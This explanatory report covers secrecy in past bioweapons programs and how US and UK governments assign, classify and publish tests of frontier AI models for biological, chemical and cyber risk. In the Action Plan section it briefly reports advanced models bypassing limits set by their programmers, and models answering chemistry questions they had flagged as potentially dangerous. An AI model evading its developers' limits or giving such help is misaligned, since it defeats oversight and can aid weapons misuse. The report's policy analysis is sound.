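Secrecy directly harmed the work in some of these cases. Aum Shinrikyo moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons and lost tacit knowledge in the move. Covert programs also tended to be staffed for loyalty over skill and organized to avoid detection. But all three programs that failed were small as well as covert, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of size. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not claim that it can. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, she listed secrecy among several factors whose combined effect exceeded the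 sum of their separate effects.

### Inside the Soviet compartments

*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a 2025 paper by Amy Smithson, describes how the Soviet program divided up its secrets. Smithson had visited 16 of the program's facilities and interviewed more than 100 of its scientists. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs and were surprised to be told not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories.

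The program gave its best scientists access to higher levels of secrecy, and they signed a new secrecy agreement at each one. At the second level, they were told that their work was purely a defence against an American weapons program. Those who reached the third learned that it was offensive. At the fourth, they received details of specific weapons and some of the connections between them. The program employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, and few knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

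Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that this fragmentation kept advances at one site from reaching the others. She also described staff who focused on following procedure and sometimes faked results. Despite starting 20 years earlier, the Soviet Union had achieved only about as much as the United States by the 1960s. Secrecy was one reason, and another was the state's decades of support for Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural scientist who rejected genetics and helped drive out biologists who disagreed.

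Lysenko's influence explains the program's last two decades less well, because the program expanded enormously in that period and took up genetic engineering. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the program never produced a finished weapon based on an engineered microbe. Smithson credits it with much more, including many engineered strains. They may disagree partly about what counts as success, since a strain that works in a laboratory still needs much more work to become a weapon.

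Jacques Hymans, one of the book's reviewers, asked how such a badly organized Soviet program had achieved anything. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists places to work out of Moscow's reach. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists had little autonomy, and that some facility directors had made progress in spite of the system. She added that South Africa's program was completely free of political and military control and still failed.

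Documents could settle some of this, but Russia keeps its archives closed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the program. Historians therefore depend on accounts from former staff, who may find it easier to blame the system than their own scientific work.

### Does the finding apply to defensive laboratories?

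Much of the damage in the covert programs came from pressures that a lawful laboratory does not face. A laboratory such as NBACC, the Homeland Security center at Fort Detrick, does not have to hide its existence or choose scientists for their political loyalty. Its staff can attend conferences and publish their unclassified work.

The American weapons program most resembles a modern US laboratory of the five cases, and it least supports the idea that secrecy harms research. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her reviewers blamed its disappointing results mainly on poor coordination, reorganizations and weak political backing. The program's rules even made some university scientists share more than they wanted.

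The Manhattan Project was also secret, and it succeeded in building the atomic bomb. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, credits Robert Oppenheimer, who ran its Los Alamos laboratory, with minimizing bureaucracy and encouraging exchanges between different parts of the program. Isolating a whole laboratory from outsiders may therefore do less harm than isolating groups within it from each other. That is plausible, but the Manhattan Project also had far more money and higher priority than the biological programs.

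The ban on talking to neighbours is the part of the Soviet experience most likely to apply to a defensive laboratory. If two cleared virologists in the same corridor cannot compare their work, neither can learn the other's skills or notice the other's mistakes. How much this matters would depend on how many projects are in separate compartments. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said in 2016 that she was starting to apply her framework to biodefense research, so her comparison of weapons programs did not test the framework on biodefense.

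### Peer review behind the fence

Governments have long published classified journals so that cleared scientists can review each other's work. *Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away* (Malakoff, 2013) describes a new one on computer security, which appeared in the United States in September 2013. Its co-editor William Martin, of the National Security Agency, and his colleagues had argued that the lack of a peer-reviewed outlet was hurting the quality and slowing the progress of sensitive research. They had a journal to promote, but as insiders they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of secret work. The journal asked authors for titles and abstracts that could appear in public indexes, which lets outsiders learn that a study exists.

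A classified journal still has fewer possible reviewers than an open one. Suppose 300 specialists in the world could judge a study of a rare disease. If one in ten holds the right clearance, and a third of those have access to the compartment, only ten people could review the study. Some of them probably did the work or supervised it.

Those ten might review it more thoroughly than journal reviewers, who usually see only a manuscript, because an agency can let them examine the raw data, visit the laboratory and question the technicians. But people who work on the same program may share its assumptions, as the CIA's specialists on Iraq did. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates in classified and unclassified biology, so arguments about the quality of internal review rest mostly on what seems plausible.

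Galison argued that secrecy has protected bad projects. He cited the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, a special access program that cost about $2.7 billion and never worked, and a missile project that cost $3.9 billion. In his view, open international review would also have stopped the atomic-powered airplane and the X-ray laser. He did not compare secret projects with open ones, so his examples do not show that secret projects fail more often, and none of them comes from biology.

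Secrecy can also make old results inaccessible. In 1995 the National Research Council and the Department of Energy estimated that the department held 280 million classified pages. Its staff would have needed 9,000 years to review them, even if no new pages were added. Galison found that need-to-know also isolated the people who decided what to classify, so each branch developed its own routines.

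Scientists sometimes destroy results instead of keeping a secret record of them. David Franz, a former commander of the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, told Malakoff that in the 1990s its scientists accidentally created a virus strain that resisted a potential treatment. They discussed it and destroyed the entire experiment. Nobody could then steal the strain, but without a record to warn them, another team could repeat the accident.

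### What vetting missed in the Ivins case

The safety of a compartment depends on the people who have access to it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, alone prepared and mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. CBS News reported that he died in 2008, apparently by suicide, after learning that the Justice Department planned to indict him. The following year, federal judge Royce Lamberth authorized a panel of mostly psychiatrists to study Ivins's mental health and suggest how to prevent similar attacks.

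In March 2011, the panel concluded that his "decades-long history of mental problems" should have disqualified him from holding a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens, as quoted by Lawfare. He had not disclosed his illness on medical forms, and officials had not followed up on his troubling behaviour, according to The Washington Times (2011). The panel found that the disqualifying information was in his medical records and that staff could have obtained it "had it been pursued", ABC News (2011) reported.

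An Army spokeswoman told CBS News that Ivins received a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and that the Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. If he had no earlier clearance, a better clearance investigation could not have prevented the attacks, although stricter screening for laboratory access might have. The Army took away his access to the anthrax strain in November 2007, after the FBI raided his house. It barred him from all its laboratories in March 2008 because he had not promptly reported an accident.

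Need-to-know would not have stopped him either. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines, so his job gave him a legitimate reason to handle the microbe.

There are still doubts about Ivins's guilt. The Justice Department never charged him, and the National Academies found the scientific evidence inconclusive. Several members of Congress, including Senator Patrick Leahy, one of the targets, doubted that he had acted alone. The psychiatric panel considered the FBI's case persuasive, and Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) suggested that its review might be the closest substitute for a trial. But the panel relied on the investigators' files, and no defence lawyer cross-examined witnesses. Evidence that Ivins was psychologically capable of the crime is also not evidence that he committed it.

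The Army missed Bruce Ivins's medical history whether or not he was guilty. But if he was innocent, better screening would not have prevented the attacks. It is also hard to say how strict screening should be. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed in a "bioterrorist profile". Most people with a history of mental illness never attack anyone, and a rule that excluded them all would keep many harmless scientists out of laboratories and might lead others to avoid treatment or hide it.

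### What one insider can take

Defenders of compartments argue that a spy or defector can reveal only what he knows. The Soviet program offers some support. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet Smithson dates the first escape by a high-level defector to 1989, and most of the other employees could have described only a small part of the program. But the KGB also watched the staff constantly and many lived in closed cities, so compartments were not the only protection.

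Compartments protect much less against senior people, who need a wide view to run a program. Ken Alibek, deputy director of the Soviet program's civilian branch, had access to information about all of it and later published an account. Compartments also do little to stop someone from stealing a dangerous microbe, because the thief may need nothing from the other compartments.

Even a well-kept secret may not last long if other countries can discover it for themselves. In 1970 a Pentagon task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz argued that there was far too much secrecy. By then Britain and China had built hydrogen bombs, despite American and Soviet efforts to control the technology. Meanwhile, the United States led in transistors and computers, where it had allowed open research. Openness does not fully explain that lead, because commercial demand also helped those fields grow. The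 hydrogen bomb might also have spread faster without secrecy. Even a delay of a few years can be valuable if a laboratory uses it to finish a vaccine.

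## How did US directives send AI testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to security agencies?

Presidents Biden and Trump each had to decide how secret the government's AI tests should be. Officials test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to find out whether the models could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Some useful test questions draw on classified information, and a record of what a model answered correctly could help an attacker.

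In 2024, Biden assigned testing of AI for nuclear risk to the Department of Energy and unclassified testing for chemical and biological risk to the Commerce Department. He also told several agencies to plan classified chemical and biological tests. Trump cancelled those instructions in June 2026. The directives he published that month put security agencies in charge of testing, but they cover hacking and the government's own use of AI and don't mention biology.

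### Biden's division of the work

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. It assigned agencies AI safety tasks and called for a separate directive on national security. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The separate directive, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lasted longer. Biden signed the memorandum, which officials call NSM-25, on October 24, 2024, and it stayed in force until June 2026. Section 3.3 divided the tests by type of risk and by whether they used classified information.

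| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Commerce | Several agencies to write a plan; Energy to set up a pilot project |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Energy |
| Cyber | Commerce | National Security Agency |

Section 3.3(c) made Commerce's AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI and then CAISSI, the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute was to lead unclassified testing of models before their release, covering biosecurity, chemical weapons, hacking and the models' ability to act on their own. Developers took part voluntarily.

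Section 3.3(e) gave the institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two unreleased models, partly to see whether they could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. The institute had to share the results with the developers and the president's national security adviser, and send the president a summary of its findings at least once a year. Because this work was unclassified, the institute's staff could discuss a model's dangerous answers with company engineers who had no security clearance.

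Section 3.3(f) covered classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, acting mainly through the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, had the same deadline for trying to develop tests of nuclear and radiological risk.

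The Energy Department's testers could use classified threat reports and Restricted Data, nuclear weapons information that is classified from the moment it is created. They had to build automated tests, an interface for human testers, and technical and legal arrangements for moving a company's model into a secure facility. They then had to test a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, unmodified and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more capable.

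Biden also required any agency that tested a model to share its results with Commerce's institute within 30 days. But the rule applied only as far as protections for classified information allowed, so an institute employee without a clearance could not have read the NSA's classified findings.

### A slower start for biology

Section 3.3(g) committed the government to "advance" classified chemical and biological evaluations, starting with a roadmap. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Commerce's institute had 210 days to write it, in consultation with the Pentagon. They had to consider which classified evaluations mattered most, how large to make them, how to protect sensitive information and how to keep the work going. DHS would supply information about threats, judge whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results. Energy had 270 days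 to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run classified tests.

Different classification rules probably explain the slower start. Uncleared testers at Commerce could hardly have asked a model detailed questions about nuclear weapons, because both the questions and the correct answers might be Restricted Data. Most biological knowledge is public, so testers can learn a lot about a model without using classified information. They need classified tests mainly for information that textbooks leave out, such as which obstacles a particular foreign program failed to overcome.

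The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody "misconstrued" evaluations and simulations "as offensive capability development". The CIA's Clear Vision project, which built a replica of a Soviet germ bomb, had run into a similar problem. To find out whether a model gives good advice about a weapon, a tester has to ask for that advice and judge whether it would work. The record of a thorough test could therefore look much like a weapons program's planning notes.

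AI testing has an easily stated defensive purpose, because a developer who receives a worrying result can add safeguards or delay the release. Gerald Epstein wanted biodefense projects to inform decisions like these, but a foreign government can't judge an evaluation by that standard if it doesn't know which decision the evaluation is meant to inform.

The roadmap was due on May 22, 2025, and the pilot project on July 21, both during the Trump administration. The agencies had to share the roadmap with the national security adviser but did not have to publish it, and the pilot was for classified work, so officials could have completed both without announcing them.

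Biden's memorandum also assigned unclassified work on biology. The National Science Foundation had 180 days to try to get universities and scientific publishers to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data that someone could misuse. White House offices had 540 days, until April 2026, to write guidance on the benefits and risks of biological research done on computers. These tasks were part of an older debate over what biologists should publish, and they let scientists decide much of it.

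### The Action Plan and the turn toward cybersecurity

Trump at first promised AI companies fewer rules. On January 23, 2025, he ordered officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced models. His July 2025 AI Action Plan described a race for "global dominance", mainly against China, and called for removing regulatory barriers (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). The plan did not cancel Biden's memorandum, so Commerce formally still led the unclassified tests for biological risk.

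Commerce also had agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that these agreements did not require the government to tell the public about the tests and did not cover every developer of frontier models.

Klare attributes the administration's later change of course to several events, none of them involving biology. Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in existing software that hackers could exploit. Other advanced models had bypassed limits set by their programmers. Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing whether the company could forbid certain military uses of its models. Trump's two directives of June 2026 respond to these concerns, which may be why they leave out biological weapons.

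### The June 2 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian government networks 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a designation the NSA's director makes after consulting other security and White House officials.

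Those agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether its model was covered. If it was, the company could give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and work with the officials to choose those partners. Trump ruled out using this section of the order to require a licence or advance approval for a new model.

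The order gives no agency a role in testing for biological, chemical or nuclear risk. Its testing section mentions the Commerce Department only as a department to consult, through its standards institute. The order's closest reference to health is to rural hospitals, which are among the organizations that might receive AI tools to protect their computers.

### The June 5 memorandum

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". Trump's list of recipients omits three officials who were on Biden's: the secretary of commerce, the secretary of health and human services, and the director of the White House pandemic office. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention Commerce or testing AI for chemical,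 biological or nuclear risk.

Trump's directive gave the Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. White House officials would review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may become public. Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

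These tests mostly concern whether an AI system is safe for the government to use, meaning that it works reliably, resists tampering and stays under control. That is a separate question from whether an outsider could use the same model to help make a weapon, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Biden's memorandum directed Commerce's institute to look for dangers to the public, and left each agency to decide whether a model suited its own national security work.

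In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz differed on how much had changed. Nguyen, a former NSA official, wrote that Biden had sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body, while Trump "brings testing in-house". He argued that the government needs its own means of checking the AI it depends on, because it did not build that AI and cannot easily replace it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in how the policy affects national security agencies.

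The move toward security agencies began under Biden, who gave classified cyber tests to the NSA and nuclear tests to the Department of Energy. But Biden also set up unclassified testing at the Department of Commerce, and Trump's memorandum has no equivalent.

It is unclear how much else ended with Biden's memorandum. Trump did not define "associated guidance", which could include the chemical and biological roadmap if the agencies had written one. An Energy pilot project might not count as guidance. Cancelling a presidential instruction also does not by itself forbid the work it ordered, so Energy and Commerce could continue testing under their ordinary legal powers and their agreements with companies.

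Trump promised a classified annex to his memorandum within 90 days, by September 3. The annex could assign biological testing to any agency without the public knowing. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, but he published the basic division of testing among agencies.

Suppose a company finishes a model that could coach an amateur through difficult laboratory work but is only average at hacking. Under Biden's memorandum, the company could have offered the model to Commerce before release, and Commerce would have had instructions to test the model's knowledge of biology. Under the June 2 order, the company could ask the NSA whether the model was covered. The NSA would measure the model's hacking ability and presumably find it below the threshold, so the company would have no reason under the order to give officials 30 days of access. Commerce or Energy could still test the model's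 knowledge of biology if the company agreed, but neither of Trump's directives includes an instruction to do so.

### The framework nobody outside has seen

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

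A group of senators asked for more openness that month. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they called for a public framework and argued that clear standards would strengthen national security, because companies would keep building trusted American models and customers would keep using them. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary", which would have let officials publish the rules and keep the sensitive details secret.

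In September, groups as different as the consumer organization Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked for the framework's public release.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had requested the records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask for federal documents. On September 1 it sued two White House offices and the Treasury and Commerce departments. The group agreed that frontier models need rigorous testing, but in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) it objected that the executive branch was using rules that neither Congress nor the public could see to choose which companies could release their products and which customers could use them.

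The group wanted a court to order the release of the unclassified records by September 30. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved.

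The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to a few kinds of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government still refused to produce key documents. Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI disputes, summarized the government's October 30 letter in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Officials had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

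One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a May draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies specifying which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest message is dated June 25, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

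The government said releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". That wording falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret. It also cited confidential business information, legal advice and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with an earlier article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, which described the hacking benchmark as classified but the framework as unclassified. The site may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the framework later. The framework may also contain both classified and unclassified material. The markings on each portion would probably settle the question, but the government withheld all seven pages and said it could not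 release any part of them.

The framework probably deals mainly with hacking. Trump's order called for one built around a cyber benchmark, and the government cited a cybersecurity law as one reason for withholding the document. But no one can rule out a section on biology without reading the seven pages.

### What governs biological testing now

Since June 2026, biological testing has depended mainly on voluntary agreements, agencies' general powers and whatever Trump has ordered in secret. Commerce no longer has the instructions Biden gave it, but its work continues. On October 28, Scale AI published DualChem, 600 chemistry questions made in partnership with Commerce's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions measure how much a model helps a user with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses.

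Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half correctly. Even when the models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. The project shows that unclassified testing for chemical risk has continued after the loss of Biden's memorandum. It is weaker evidence about biology, and the partnership with Scale dates from February 2025, well before Trump's new directives. Commerce's own tests are also harder for the public to follow. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings.

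In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that Trump administration officials were reviving biosecurity work they had cut, because they feared that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. That work might include classified tests of AI models.

Outsiders cannot currently tell from Trump's public directives whether any security agency tests frontier models for biological risk, which models it has tested or what happens when a model does badly. Congress could at least assign responsibility for this testing by law. The Congressional Research Service noted that members had already proposed requiring evaluations of some AI models before release. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), has an appendix on legislative proposals about biosecurity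 and AI.

### The case for the security route

Security agencies know things about weapons that other testers do not. Former weapons scientists and intelligence analysts can identify the steps that stalled real weapons programs, which a biologist who has read only the published literature may not know. A tester with that knowledge can ask a model about those steps. But the list of questions would show an attacker which steps are hardest, so the tester has good reason to classify it.

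The results can be sensitive too. If testers find that a released model gives dangerous help that competing models refuse to give, publishing the finding would show attackers which model to use. As with a weakness in a vaccine, this reason for secrecy lasts only until someone fixes the problem. In nuclear testing, the law on Restricted Data leaves the government little choice about secrecy.

Testers also need to keep their questions away from the models. Max Fenkell, who handles government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so a good test must use questions that are new to them. This is a good reason to keep questions private, but not to classify them. Scale says it held back DualChem's data, which a company can do with ordinary contracts and computer security.

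### The case against it

If a security agency classifies a whole biology test because a few questions draw on intelligence, it loses the help of most people who could find mistakes in it. A biologist without clearance can't point out that an answer marked as dangerous wouldn't work in a laboratory. A developer's engineers may learn that their model failed without learning which answers to fix. Biden's division of the work reduced this problem by using classified tests to supplement Commerce's unclassified ones.

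Secrecy also makes the tests look more suspicious to other countries. In his memorandum, Biden at least disclosed that the United States planned secret evaluations of biological threats and would guard against confusion with weapons development. If Trump's classified annex continues those evaluations, foreign governments have no public statement of their purpose or limits.

Another objection is that secret testing can give officials unsupervised power over companies. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the records case, told Marcus that keeping the rules secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and that openness could prevent mistakes. She did not say officials had favoured a particular company, and the withheld records might show that they chose partners fairly. But companies left off the list have no published standard to appeal to.

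The framework is voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that knows this may not feel free to refuse a review.

The Congressional Research Service also warned that some developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems creates a target for spies and hackers. Security agencies are used to protecting such material, but a single theft could expose several companies at once.

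Most of the arguments for secrecy apply to test questions, threat reports and recent failures. They are much weaker reasons to hide which agency does the testing, which risks it covers or how it chooses the companies that get early access. In 2024, Biden published which agency does the testing and which risks it covers without publishing any classified questions.

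## How did the AI safety institutes become security institutes?

In February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). That June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so only the British name gained the word "security". Both institutes kept their job of testing models for biological risk. The larger changes came in 2026, when White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and asked two American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

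### Britain's change of name

Britain's Conservative government set up its institute in November 2023. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), put both safety and security within the institute's scope and set four priorities for early tests. One was whether models could help people misuse biology or chemistry, commit cybercrime or acquire weapons. The others were weaknesses in models' safeguards, the danger of people losing control of an AI system, and harms to society such as bias and discrimination.

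Ministers also argued in 2023 that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests require "access to very sensitive knowledge". They promised to make the institute's work available to the world, but would share test results only where that was safe.

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's Labour government, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study. Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But he said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth,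 said it had focused on security from the start.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counted as bias. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a House of Commons committee that other programs in his department were dealing with bias. The institute's 2023 priorities had included bias but not freedom of speech, so he was ruling out some work that the institute had never planned. He may have wanted to reassure people who associated AI safety with policing speech.

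*Fortune* reported the change under the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). The headline overstates the change if "safety" includes keeping AI under human control. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said the government must not ignore this.

Some of the institute's security partners were not new either. Kyle said its scientists were already working closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess what models could do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. In October 2025 a minister, Lloyd, again listed chemical and biological risks in the institute's remit, along with crime, hacking and AI systems that act on their own (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

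### The American change of name

President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, published a strategy in May 2024 for the US institute, which is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute would advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support cooperation, including a global network of similar institutes.

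The American institute was also working with security agencies well before "safety" was removed from its name. In November 2024 it began chairing a task force on testing AI for national security risks, including chemical and biological ones. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Pentagon, including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

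President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the change on June 3, 2025. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he kept the centre in charge of unclassified testing for national security risks. The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to develop tests with the Pentagon, the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

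| | UK AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks; research on loss of control | Unclassified tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks; voluntary agreements with companies; work with security agencies |
| Added | A criminal misuse team; an instruction to test models wherever they come from | Comparing American and foreign AI; looking for hidden flaws in rivals' models; opposing foreign regulation of American technology |
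| Dropped or no longer mentioned | Work on bias | The global network of safety institutes; models' ability to act on their own |

Neither government announced staff cuts. Lutnick's list of risks left out models that act on their own, but he introduced the list with "such as", so the omission did not bar the centre from studying them.

Observers disagreed about how much Lutnick had changed the institute. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability, toward speed and global competition. Lutnick kept the biological testing, which fits MacKenzie's description, but the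 new duties fit Carvao's, since measuring the AI race and resisting foreign rules have little to do with preventing misuse.

### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still in the hiring process. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

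His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked for the Office of Naval Research. He had also run defence programs at the White House science office, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned on July 20 after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

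### The public reports stop

In early June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out Trump's new order on AI and cybersecurity. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results within the government. White House officials also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

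The dispute divided the administration. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more money and responsibility. The company had an interest in this because analysts expected security officials to be more likely than CAISI to delay a release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that excessive testing could slow companies down, whoever did it.

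Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt on June 26. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible", according to his office. He pointed to the centre's public evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which it warned American businesses about security flaws. Those reports served the purpose Lutnick had given the centre in 2025, so it is unclear why a government focused on competition with China would stop them. Budd did not discuss biology, where officials might have better reasons to withhold results.

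Officials had linked the halt to carrying out Trump's order. In August, after the White House finished the order's framework, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The reports had still not resumed in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then the halt, which began as temporary, had lasted five months, though other work under the order may have been unfinished.

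### CAISSI and the White House

In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the centre took its third name in 17 months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it and gave a senior Pentagon official a leading role.

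On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or play down findings on subjects such as bioweapons to please the technology industry. Supporters thought working more closely with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has shown that officials changed a finding, but the centre no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if they did.

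The centre could use more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, put the British budget at about £66 million a year.

### Britain keeps publishing

UK AISI kept publishing after it changed its name. In December 2025 it released a report on trends in advanced AI, based on two years of tests that included biology and chemistry. DSIT, the department then responsible for the institute, said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the government would publish such reports regularly. In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* of April 2026, ministers used the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model to warn companies about hacking.

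This openness had limits. When asked in January which companies had given the institute early access to their models, the AI minister refused to give a "running commentary" on models under test (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). In September Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when members were away. He told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was not how public institutions should treat Parliament (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

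### Britain's access to American models

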